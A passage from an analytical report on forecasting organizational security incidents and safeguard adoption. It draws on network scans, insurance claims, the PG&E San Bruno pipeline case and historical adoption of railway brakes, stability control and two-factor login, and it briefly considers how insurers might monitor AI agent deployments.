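The sample of 96 records is also small for a model that estimates about 40 quantities. The method for calculating the margin of error works best with many years of data, but the sample covers only four, so the result is probably less certain than the published figures suggest. The estimate may also be too small if new systems helped agencies detect more incidents.

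### Whether researchers can still check the pattern

Official figures for 2024 to 2026 aren't detailed enough to repeat the study. According to GAO, the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. That leaves about 20 percent for new ones, close to the average in the 2012–2015 data. Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026) reports a record request of $75.7 billion for civilian agencies' IT in fiscal 2027, but that total doesn't show how much would go to new systems.

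The study also needs spending data for each agency, and the government is closing the dashboard that provided them. Gregory Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, announced in his *Open Letter to the American Taxpayer* that from April 2026 agencies would focus on legally required data, which would remain public. Federal News Network's *OMB to refresh the Federal IT Dashboard* (2026) reported that, as of May, the government had given few details about what those data would include. Kristine Lam, a former federal policy analyst, said that agencies entered the dashboard data by hand and that the published figures were out of date and sometimes inaccurate. Similar errors may have affected the 2012–2015 figures.

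Incident counts from before and after 2016 aren't directly comparable, because agencies no longer had to report incidents that didn't affect their operations. The government-wide total fell 60 percent that year, from 77,183 to 30,899. In fiscal 2023, it was 32,211, up almost 10 percent from the year before, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). That was still the latest count on GAO's *Cybersecurity* page in October 2026. HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* mentions more than 30,000 incidents that CISA handled in 2025, but this figure isn't broken down by agency and may cover different kinds of incident.

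The governance scores have changed as well. OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) describes a multi-year evaluation cycle that began in fiscal 2022, so recent ratings don't match the older scores. Researchers might still be able to test the pattern for 2018 to 2023, because the incident categories have been consistent since 2018, according to GovWin's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Metrics Indicate Opportunities*. They would need saved dashboard data and incident counts for each agency.

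Until someone does this, a forecaster should make only small adjustments. If an agency's five-year new-systems share rises by two points, the estimates in the table imply between 2 and 11 percent fewer incidents. An ordinary year's change in reported incidents could easily hide a reduction of that size.

Spending on new systems may be more useful for forecasting controls, because a new system can make encryption or detailed logging possible for the first time. But the agency has to finish the project, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing only three of the ten old systems that GAO identified in 2019 as most in need of it. If a company's AI agents use an old database that can't log their actions, a funded plan to replace it is better evidence of future logging than a general increase in the security budget, but a forecaster should still allow for a long delay.

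## Network scans and insurance claims: predictors that compete with budgets

A forecaster who can examine an organization's systems may not need to know its budget. Anyone can check some of those systems over the internet, and insurers ask about many of the others before they sell a policy. A budget is only an indirect sign of which controls are in place, so direct evidence should predict incidents better.

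### Signs of neglect visible from outside

In 2015, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested whether outsiders could forecast an organization's security incidents without its help. They collected 258 measurements of each network. Five recorded how common a particular misconfiguration was. The table shows how much weight each had in the final forecast, out of 100 percent for all 258. (Name servers translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other.)

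| Misconfiguration | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Website certificates that browsers don't trust | 15.3% |
| Name servers that answer queries from anyone | 9.3% |
| Name servers without a standard defense against forged answers | 4.7% |
| Mail servers that forward anyone's email | 1.7% |
| Faulty announcements of internet routes | 1.3% |

Another 180 measurements came from public blacklists. For each of 60 days, Liu and colleagues counted the organization's addresses that appeared on lists for spam, for phishing and malicious software, and for scanning other networks. A further 72 measurements summarized these counts, for instance by how long periods with high counts lasted and how often they recurred. The last measurement was the size of the network.

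Liu and colleagues matched the measurements with more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014, excluding stolen equipment and deliberate misuse by staff. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees into a single risk score. They trained it on the earlier half of the incidents and a similar number of randomly chosen organizations with no reported incident. They then tested it on the later half, so the results measure how well it forecasts.

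The classifier flagged 90 percent of the organizations that went on to have a reported incident (the true positive rate) and 10 percent of the others (the false positive rate). With a stricter threshold, the rates were 88 and 4 percent. On the largest set of incidents, the results held up when the forecast covered up to a year instead of a month.

Liu and colleagues treat the five misconfigurations as symptoms of poor management, and attackers can get in without using any of them. When the classifier had only one group of measurements, the misconfigurations gave the worst forecasts and the summaries of bad spells gave the best. How quickly an organization cleans up infected machines probably depends on how its staff work, which a budget doesn't show.

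### From error rates to a forecast

A flagged firm's chance of a breach can be much lower than the classifier's true positive rate, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how often breaches happen at comparable firms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 firms, or 5 percent, will have a breach. With a true positive rate of 90 percent, the classifier flags 45 of those 50, but it also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged firms, or 32 percent, will have a breach, compared with 5 of the 860 unflagged firms, or 0.6 percent.

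The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Here it is 90/10, or 9. The odds of a breach start at 1 to 19, and multiplying by 9 makes them 9 to 19, which is a probability of 32 percent. The table shows this calculation for three pairs of rates that Liu and colleagues report.

| True positives | False positives | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a breach if flagged, 5% base rate | Chance if flagged, 1% base rate |
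|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% | 8% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 46% | 14% |
| 88% | 4% | 22 | 54% | 18% |

False alarms matter most when breaches are rare. If 5 percent of firms are breached, a classifier that caught every breach but still wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other firms would raise the share of flagged firms that are breached only from 32 percent to 34 percent.

The base rate can also change while the classifier stays the same. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer, reports that businesses are twice as likely to have a cyber incident as they were five years ago. If the base rate had doubled from 2.5 to 5 percent, a flagged business's chance of an incident would have risen from 19 to 32 percent.

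The published error rates probably overstate the method's accuracy. Liu and colleagues drew the organizations without incidents at random from about 2.9 million networks, many of them presumably small and obscure. Organizations with publicly reported incidents tend to be large enough to make the news. Network size was one of the measurements, and blacklist counts also rise with size, so the classifier was partly detecting size. It would probably do worse at separating two companies of the same size. Two of the researchers were affiliated with QuadMetrics, which sold security ratings of this kind.

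### Later tests against insurance claims

Researchers have extended this work since 2015. According to Gandal and colleagues, one study added information about industries, and another found a link between the number of network ports an organization left open and infected machines on its network.

In 2024, Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and Bitsight, which rates companies' security from outside, ran a larger test. Global Reinsurance puts the sample at 62,000 organizations in 67 countries. The fifth of companies with the weakest controls were almost seven times as likely to make a claim as the fifth with the strongest, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024). Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims* lists website certificates and name-server security among the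 useful signs, so some of the 2013 signs were still useful a decade later.

A sevenfold gap is less useful to a forecaster than it sounds, because it compares the two extremes. If the average chance of a claim is 5 percent and the risk rises evenly from the safest fifth to the riskiest, the riskiest fifth would have a chance of about 9 percent. Even if the other four-fifths were all as safe as the safest, the riskiest fifth's chance would be only 16 percent, half of what the 2015 error rates imply. These figures are probably more realistic for a forecaster comparing established companies.

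Forecasting the number of incidents is harder than forecasting whether any will occur. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) attributes this to data in which most organizations have no recorded incidents and a few have many.

### Controls that went with fewer claims

Insurers can also compare what applicants say about their controls with their later claims, as the insurance broker Marsh has done for thousands of organizations. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranks network hardening (secure settings and the removal of unneeded functions) first, followed by software that detects attacks on individual computers, logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident planning.

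The published differences are modest. Organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious cyber event, which would lower a 5 percent forecast to 4.4 percent. Each additional 25 percent of computers with detection software was associated with a 10 percent lower chance of a breach. If those reductions compound, going from no coverage to full coverage lowers the chance by about a third. Gandal and colleagues estimated a larger reduction, of nearly half, from 80 to 42 percent, for six basic controls at highly exposed Israeli firms.

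An earlier study by the same group (Marsh McLennan, 2023) found that organizations with automated hardening were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, a much larger figure. An organization that automates its security settings probably does many other things well, so the automation itself may explain little of that gap.

Two-factor login is a useful control, but it no longer predicts much because almost every organization reports having it. *No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026) reports that between 90 and 100 percent of organizations in Marsh's 2025 data said they had it, so the answer hardly separates one applicant from another. The type of two-factor login still matters, since phishing-resistant methods were associated with a 9 percent lower chance of a breach than other methods. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that organizations did better when they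 enforced phishing-resistant methods on every account.

According to Team Cymru, Coalition researcher Daniel Woods examined claims data and found no measurable reduction in risk from two-factor login. But policyholders with one model of Cisco network device filed claims at five times the rate of their peers. The device a company uses for remote access may therefore be more informative than its answer about two-factor login, though companies with such devices may differ in other ways too.

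Aon, another broker, found that ransomware frequency was less closely linked to recorded controls at large companies than at smaller ones. One possible reason is that large companies had fewer recorded weaknesses, which leaves less variation to explain.

### Why claims data can understate a control

Insurers choose their customers, so claims data leave out many of the worst risks. In the Gallagher Re study, insurers could cut their loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by up to 16 percent by dropping the organizations most at risk, according to Carrier Management (2024). Many insurers already refuse applicants without two-factor login. The answer to such applicants is now "probably an outright no", according to a British broker quoted by Herzenstein.

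This selection can hide most of a control's effect. Suppose two-factor login halves the chance of a claim, from 10 to 5 percent at companies with otherwise weak security and from 4 to 2 percent at those with otherwise strong security. An insurer accepts equal numbers of weak and strong companies with two-factor login, so their average chance of a claim is 3.5 percent. It accepts companies without two-factor login only if they are otherwise strong, so their average is 4 percent. In the insurer's records, two-factor login seems to cut claims by an eighth instead of half.

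Wrong answers have a similar effect, because they put unprotected companies in the protected group. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer that had said it used two-factor login on its administrators' accounts but used it only on its firewall. Attackers got in through an administrator's account, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. An honest "yes" can also mislead if a company uses two-factor login on only some of its systems. Minutes published by NAIC (2024), the association of US insurance regulators, record Woods's example of Change Healthcare, a payments company that used it in some places but not on its remote-access network.

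Other biases make controls look more effective than they are. Organizations that rehearse for breaches also tend to have better controls overall, as Marsh points out. The sources have commercial interests too. Marsh sells insurance and advice, Bitsight sells ratings, and Herzenstein's employer sells login software. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a control when setting prices, but it may still not publish its less flattering results.

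Any single measure can also mislead because, in the model of Woods and Böhme, it is only a symptom of an organization's underlying security. An untrusted certificate may be a sign of careless management, but managers can replace it without becoming more careful. Liu and colleagues got their best forecasts by combining all their measurements.

### Comparison with budgets

The table compares a security budget with the two alternatives.

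| | Security budget | Outside scan | Insurance questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for incidents | Low, and higher spending often goes with more incidents | Moderate | Low for each answer, better when combined |
| Availability | Usually private, apart from survey averages | Open to anyone with the tools or a subscription | Insurers and brokers only |
| Delay | Up to a year, plus the time needed to install controls | Days or weeks | Up to a year |
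| Easiest way to distort it | Count ordinary IT costs as security | Fix only the visible faults | Answer "yes" when coverage is partial |

Liu and colleagues tested manipulation only of the training data, and found that mislabeling 20 percent of the organizations without incidents as victims made the forecasts slightly worse. They didn't test what happens when organizations know which signs affect the forecasts and fix those. That seems the more likely problem now that insurers use scans to set prices.

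A budget probably adds little to an incident forecast once the forecaster has a good scan and knows the company's size and industry. Liu and colleagues didn't measure spending, however, so their study can't confirm this. A budget is more useful for forecasting controls, because a scan shows only what is in place today.

Insurers' records could also help forecast whether risks will be controlled, because they show how quickly the adoption of controls changes. According to Herzenstein, the share of organizations in Marsh's data with target times for fixing serious software flaws rose from 24 to 89 percent between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, the share that used a dedicated system to manage administrator rights on individual computers fell from 35 to 27 percent. Pressure from insurers may speed up the adoption of some controls, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that all of them will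 spread.

### Predictors for AI agents

AI agents are much harder to observe from outside. An outsider can test a customer-facing agent by sending it hostile messages, ideally with the company's permission, but has almost nothing to scan when an agent edits records inside the company.

The companies that supply the underlying AI models can see more. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, list data that these suppliers could share with insurers:

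- how often a customer replaces its access keys, and whether it has turned off the supplier's content filter
- how often the supplier blocks the customer's requests
- how often agents take high-impact actions, such as moving money or running code
- whether human approval steps are triggered when they should be.

Old access keys and runs of blocked requests resemble the measurements that worked for networks. The keys are a kind of misconfiguration, and the runs are a kind of bad spell. By analogy with the 2015 results, the time a company takes to deal with blocked requests may be a better predictor than the number of requests. Three suppliers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so a few agreements could cover most companies. Outside forecasters would still need access to the data, and researchers would have to test it against later incidents.

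The same data would measure exposure. Trout and colleagues estimate that each year from 2023 to 2025, reported AI incidents doubled while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. They consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions, but the example shows why a forecaster needs to know how much a company uses its agents as well as how many incidents it reports.

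Claims studies will take time to become useful. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. By the time an insurer has matched two years of applications with claims, the oldest records will be about agents far less capable than those in use. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system repeatedly, under normal conditions and under attack. Trout's employer sells AI insurance services and would benefit from such testing, but the argument about delay still holds.

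As of July 2026, most insurers neither asked about agents in detail nor excluded them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent coverage", meaning policies that don't mention AI but may still pay for its mistakes. But exclusions were spreading. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use a standard form to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms. A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to $50 million.

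An exclusion is weak evidence about a particular company's controls, because the standard form applies equally to a simple chatbot and an agent that moves money. The price of explicit coverage would be more informative. If an insurer charges $100,000 a year and keeps 10 percent as profit, at most $90,000 is left for expected losses. If a typical claim is $3 million, the implied chance of a claim in a year is at most 3 percent. Few companies have such a policy yet, and they rarely publish the price.

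## The San Bruno pipeline explosion: safety money approved but not spent

A company may not spend the safety budget it announces, and outsiders can rarely check whether it did. California gas utilities are easier to check than most companies because a state regulator approves the rates that pay for their work and they report what they spend. One utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), also had to give investigators its internal budgets after one of its pipelines exploded in San Bruno.

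According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the pipeline ruptured in a residential area on September 9, 2010. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes.

### Why the pipe failed

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E's president, traces the rupture to 1956, when PG&E moved part of the pipeline, Line 132, and installed a substandard section with a visible flaw in its lengthwise weld. The flaw grew over the following decades. On the day of the accident, poorly planned electrical work at a control station raised the pressure, and the weld gave way.

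The investigators also blamed PG&E's inspection program, which had failed to find the flaw, and the regulators who had exempted older pipelines from pressure tests. PG&E then took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because it lacked automatic or remote-controlled valves. The investigators did not list spending as a cause, so the budget could have contributed to the explosion only by way of these failures.

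### What the regulator approved and what PG&E spent

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets rates to cover a utility's expected costs, but the utility has some freedom in how it spends the money. If it spends less than expected, its shareholders can benefit. From 1997 to 2010, the commission ruled on PG&E's gas transmission costs in detail only once, for 2004. For the other years it approved settlements that mostly didn't specify how much of the revenue was for maintenance or new pipe.

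Two experts therefore had to infer what the commission had approved. Gary Harpster of Overland Consulting audited PG&E for the commission's enforcement staff, and Matthew O'Loughlin testified for PG&E. The table gives their totals for 1997 to 2010, as reported in the commission judge's ruling, *Presiding Officer's Decision* (Wetzell, 2014).

| | Approved | Spent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, Harpster | $1,021 million | $981 million | $40 million under |
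| Operations and maintenance, O'Loughlin | $1,058 million | $1,101 million | $43 million over |
| Capital projects, Harpster | $1,733 million | $1,616 million | $117 million under |
| Capital projects, O'Loughlin | $1,355 million | $1,617 million | $262 million over |

Harpster concluded that PG&E had underspent by about $157 million, while O'Loughlin concluded that it had overspent by about $305 million. They agreed almost exactly on how much PG&E had spent on capital projects but differed by $378 million on how much the commission had approved.

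Most of that disagreement concerns 2008 to 2010, when PG&E spent $610 million on capital projects. The *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013), in which CPUC enforcement staff argued the case against PG&E, explains how the experts differed. Harpster used PG&E's own forecasts, which came to $662 million, and found that it had underspent by 8 percent. O'Loughlin worked backward from the revenue in the settlement, got $335 million, and found that it had overspent by 82 percent. PG&E's budgets for those years totaled $616 million, almost exactly what it spent.

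Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a consultancy's summary of the case for PG&E, argues that spending equaled or exceeded the authorized amounts. Wetzell decided that neither method could settle the question for any year except 2004, for which both experts largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than the commission approved. That figure includes other maintenance as well as safety, because PG&E's accounts didn't separate the two.

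It is also unclear where the money went. Both experts found that the gas transmission business had earned over $400 million more than it needed for its authorized return of 11.2 percent. Even on Harpster's figures, underspending could explain less than half of that surplus. The CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division argued that PG&E had used the money for shareholders and for a reserve that supported its other businesses. O'Loughlin said he couldn't trace it. AP's *Audit* (2013) reports that Overland, in a separate audit of smaller distribution lines, found more than $50 million unspent from 1999 to 2010 and couldn't say exactly how PG&E had used it.

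### Warnings inside and outside the company

PG&E's internal records show that in 2008 it spent 30 percent less on its pipeline inspection program than its gas transmission managers had first requested. It set the program's budget 32 percent below their request in 2009 and 11 percent below in 2010. An internal review in 2007 had warned that funding at the time put "long-term reliable operation" in jeopardy.

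The work itself also declined, as the table shows. In-line inspection means sending a device full of sensors through the pipe.

| Measure | Earlier level or plan | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission pipe replaced, 2000–2010 | 165 miles planned | 25 miles |
| In-line inspection per year | 125 miles (2005–2008) | 26 miles (2009–2010) |
| Unionized maintenance workers | 302 at the peak | 220 in 2010 |
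| Reported leaks repaired on the main transmission lines | Most or all (2001–2006) | Half or fewer in 2007, 2009 and 2010 |

PG&E did not rebut this evidence, and Wetzell relied on it to find that the company had cut safety spending unlawfully. *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision* (Yip-Kikugawa and Wetzell, 2015) lists 32 violations connected with San Bruno. Only one is for cutting safety budgets, and it covers January 2008 to September 2010, although the enforcement staff had alleged cuts since 1998. CPUC (2015) announced a $1.6 billion penalty for PG&E's pipeline violations, including $850 million for safety improvements, which is more than five times the shortfall Harpster had calculated.

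Outsiders could have seen much less before the explosion. They could have compared the 2004 figures, but some of the gap may have been delayed work. Both experts found that PG&E overspent on capital projects in 2005 and 2006. In 1992, the commission expressed its "fervent hope" that PG&E would spend all the money for a program to replace old pipes, and in 2007 it required PG&E to use the program's distribution funds as intended or explain why it hadn't. PG&E also told investors in 2009 that its investment in gas transmission would fall from $250 million that year to $200 million in 2010.

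Comparing the budget with actual spending could have been falsely reassuring, because the total didn't show that work had shifted from proactive to reactive. In 2009, PG&E spent $60.3 million on pipeline maintenance, $6.3 million over budget. Managers had requested $7.1 million more than the budget, or about $61 million, so PG&E spent nearly as much as they had asked for. But it exceeded the budget only because of urgent, unplanned repairs, and that spring, $6.4 million of high-priority maintenance projects had no funding.

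### Would full spending have found the flaw?

More money would have helped only if PG&E had used it to examine the seam of this section. PG&E mostly relied on a cheaper method that couldn't detect the flawed seam, in which crews dig up and examine places where the outside of a pipe is likely to have corroded. According to the NTSB, a pressure test probably would have detected the flaw, and the enforcement staff argued that the section would have failed a proper test.

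In 2003 and 2008, PG&E raised the pressure on Line 132 to its official maximum, which allowed the company to treat manufacturing flaws as stable and skip the inspections that could detect them. Wetzell ruled that this practice was unsafe. It probably saved money, but PG&E might have continued it even with a larger inspection budget.

A rough calculation suggests that a general increase in inspection might have done little. If PG&E had kept in-line inspection at 125 miles a year in 2009 and 2010, it would have inspected about 200 more miles out of 6,438. If it had chosen those miles at random, the chance of including the San Bruno section would have been about 3 percent. The true chance could have been higher, because safety rules gave priority to populated areas, or close to zero, because PG&E had classified the line's seams as stable.

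The pipe replacement program might not have reached the failed section either. PG&E's engineers had been concerned about pipe from before 1950, and the section dated from 1956, although the commission later included Line 132 in the program's backlog.

Spending on remote-controlled valves could have reduced the damage even if nobody had found the flaw. PG&E acknowledged that such valves could have cut the time taken to isolate the rupture by about an hour. The valves are containment in Choi's sense because they make an accident less harmful without making it less likely.

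Full spending would therefore probably have reduced the risk, but the evidence doesn't support the enforcement staff's claim that underfunding made a catastrophe "inevitable."

### Companies that underspend without an accident

Nobody appears to have counted the pipeline companies that underspend on safety and never have a serious accident. Without that number, a forecaster can't tell how strongly underspending predicts an accident. Suppose that 1 percent of pipeline companies will have a deadly rupture in the next ten years, and that 80 percent of the companies that have one underspend beforehand. If 20 percent of the other companies also underspend, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a company that underspends has about a 4 percent chance of a rupture. If 60 percent of the others underspend, the ratio is about 1.3 and the chance is about 1.3 percent.

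Testimony in the case suggests that some of PG&E's practices were common. One of PG&E's witnesses said that, from about 2002 to 2010, he and his colleagues had advised companies to run their pipelines up to maximum pressure at every opportunity. Many companies had written this into their inspection programs. Wetzell thought this didn't excuse PG&E, but it means the practice alone would have been a poor predictor of which pipeline would explode.

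Larger samples can show whether a shortage of money tends to make workplaces more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records for individual workplaces with their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its industry and state. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, the injury rate at its workplaces the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate.

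Injuries were related to debt from earlier years but not to debt from the same or later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. But cash flow and cash balances had no clear link with injuries when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time.

They then studied three events that changed cash flow at some companies but not others: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. Using difference-in-differences with matched workplaces, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers the injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent. Another difference between the companies could explain one of these results but is less likely to explain all three.

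The study supports the idea that money affects safety, but it doesn't measure safety spending, which companies generally don't track. It is also an imperfect match for PG&E, because the gas transmission business was earning more than its authorized return when managers cut its budgets. Any shortage of money was elsewhere in the company, or the managers had other priorities.

Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. In a later study, Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies short of money may cut spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking rules. PG&E similarly planned in 2010 to defer all pipeline projects that neither regulations nor contracts required. A company's compliance record may therefore look good while its safety declines.

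Evidence from airlines is mixed. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers, in data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, where Madsen worked, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. This may be because managers close to a target have the most to gain from small cuts.

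A profitable period can also make work more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries at US metal mines rose with metal prices, presumably because stopping work for safety cost more. Changes that only gave mines more cash reduced injuries. A forecaster who knows only that a company is doing well can't tell which effect will be larger.

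### When a spending gap is informative

Comparing actual spending with approved spending can be more informative than the budget alone because it shows whether managers followed through on a plan. But a company may also underspend because the work cost less than expected or started late. Suppose a company's board approves $600,000 to connect 1,000 AI agents to a logging system within a year, and the company spends only $300,000. If it has connected 900 agents, it has probably found a cheaper way to do the work. If it has connected 300, a forecaster should lower the probability that it will finish on time.

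At PG&E, the miles of pipe replaced and inspected were better evidence of whether the approved safety work was done than the disputed spending totals were. The amount managers had requested also mattered, because a company that cuts a budget before approving it can then spend the full amount and show no gap between approved and actual spending.

Someone outside the company also has to see both the amount approved and the amount spent, and compare them. For most years before the explosion, the commission's settlements included no agreed figure for the amount approved. Utility Dive reports that the commission later promised to use enforceable orders and compliance reports to make PG&E spend money as ordered. Companies that deploy AI agents rarely face such requirements. Even a public promise, such as OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, gives a forecaster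 only the amount promised, and outsiders could not verify whether OpenAI kept that pledge.

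## Railway brakes, car stability control and two-factor login: how long safeguards took

PG&E had no remote-controlled valves on the pipeline that ruptured, although such valves already existed. Organizations often take years to install a safeguard after it becomes available, and a forecaster needs to know roughly how many. The safeguard lag is the time between a technology reaching a given level of use and its safeguard reaching the same level. Railroads, carmakers and employers have each taken decades to adopt a well-known safeguard, for partly different reasons.

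### Train brakes and couplers

*The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) describes how US railroad workers once joined cars by hand and stopped trains by turning brakes on top of moving cars. Air brakes let the engineer slow the whole train from the locomotive, and automatic couplers lock when two cars meet. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 and Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873, but patent dates don't show when the devices became practical on long freight trains.

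The danger of railroads was public knowledge by 1871, when Senator Sumner proposed a federal investigation into railroad deaths. Even in 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured during the year and one in 115 died. Workers bore most of this harm, but the railroads would have to pay for safety equipment. They generally opposed safety laws, mostly because of this cost and the expected disruption.

Some railroads bought air brakes before any federal law required them. By 1891, 75 to 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had them, according to notes published by Stanford University. Air brakes let railroads run heavier and faster trains, so railroads had a business reason to buy them. New couplers probably offered less commercial benefit, and they were of limited use until other railroads' cars had compatible ones.

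Fewer than 12 percent of cars and locomotives nationwide had train brakes in 1889, and more than 98 percent had them in 1910, according to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through those two points reaches 50 percent in about 1896. That estimate could be off by several years, because adoption probably sped up as the legal deadline approached.

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 (U.S. Congress, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) set that deadline at January 1, 1898. (McDonald also gives July 1, 1895, but that date applied to the height of couplers.) The act set a $100 fine for each violation and stopped railroads from arguing that workers who knew about missing equipment had accepted the risk, so railroads had to bear more of the loss from injuries.

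The act did not take full effect until August 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration attributes the delay to hard economic times, when railroads couldn't afford to withdraw cars that lacked the equipment. A second act, in 1903, required working power brakes on at least half the cars in a train. Regulators raised the minimum to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

The table shows coupling accidents per 1,000 trainmen, calculated from the yearly totals that McDonald reproduces.

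| Year | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1900 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1902 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1904 | 1.1 | 14 |
| 1908 | 0.7 | 11 |

From 1893 to 1908, the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent. The law probably doesn't explain all of this. A large part of the fall came in 1894, four years before the original deadline, perhaps because the economic slump left less freight to move. From 1894 to 1908, the rates fell by 38 and 68 percent. Injuries nearly halved between 1900 and 1902, just after the act took full effect, which is better evidence that the equipment worked. Better accident reporting may have hidden some of the later improvement.

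### Stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to spin or slide off course. It reached US buyers in model year 1995, according to *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group.

The federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been looking for ways to prevent rollovers since the early 1990s. By 2004, rollover crashes accounted for more than 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupant deaths. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2007) required stability control on nearly all new light vehicles from September 2011.

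Carmakers had begun spending on stability control before a rule required it. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) reports that 10 percent of new vehicles had it in model year 2003 and 29 percent in 2006. Manufacturers planned to reach 71 percent by 2011, but Congress had ordered a rule in 2005, so the plans may partly reflect the coming rule.

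Electronic stability control cost $111 per vehicle, or $479 if the vehicle needed antilock brakes too, and carmakers could pass that on to buyers. Buyers also received most of the benefit. In NHTSA's higher estimate, the rule requiring the system would save 2,534 lives a year, only 437 of them in crashes between vehicles. NHTSA put the net cost at less than $450,000 per life saved, yet 11 years after the system's introduction most new cars didn't have it.

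Demand for the same safeguard also varied by product. NHTSA (2015) expected that, without a further rule, 34 percent of new truck tractors and 80 percent of new large buses would have stability control in 2018.

Stability control spread much more slowly through the cars on the road. The 2015 edition of the Highway Loss Data Institute's study, *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles*, found it available on 47 percent of registered vehicles in 2014. The 2020 edition, *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles*, put the share at 69 percent in 2019, so it passed half in about 2015. It reached 80 percent in 2023. These figures overstate adoption, especially in the early years, because they include cars on which stability control was only an option. In 2008, it was standard on 9.7 percent of registered vehicles and optional on another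 10.8 percent.

The institute has repeatedly pushed back the date by which it expects 95 percent of registered vehicles to have stability control. Its 2012 estimates, reported by Automotive Fleet, implied about 2029, but it later changed the date to 2032, then 2033, and most recently 2034. The 2012 estimates also implied that half of vehicles would have the system by about 2015, which was right. One reason for the later dates may be that Americans are keeping their cars longer. The average passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, about 10 percent older than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council.

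*Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) compared similar vehicles with and without stability control and found that it cut the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7 percent.

### Two-factor login

Companies have been able to buy login tokens since the 1980s, but there is no clear date when employers recognized that passwords alone were inadequate. No general law requires US or UK businesses to use two-factor login, although some sectors have their own rules.

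The best series on two-factor login use comes from Okta, a company that sells login software. In its customers' workforces, 64 percent of users signed in with two-factor login in January 2023 (Okta, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2023*, 2023). Okta's *Use of multi-factor authentication (MFA) nearly doubles since 2020* (2023) implies that the share was only about a third in 2020, so it passed half between those dates. The share was 66 percent in January 2024 (Okta, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024*, 2024) and 70 percent a year later (Liu, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, 2025). If it rose three points a year, it would reach 95 percent in about 2033. This projection is rough because Okta changed which customers it counts and the last users may be the hardest to reach.

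Adoption of two-factor login is lower among UK businesses in general but recently grew faster, from 40 percent in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) to 47 percent in DSIT's figures a year later. The smallest UK businesses are less likely than average to use it, whereas Liu found that a smaller share of users had it in larger organizations. Both findings can be true if large organizations usually have two-factor login somewhere but are slow to extend it to every account.

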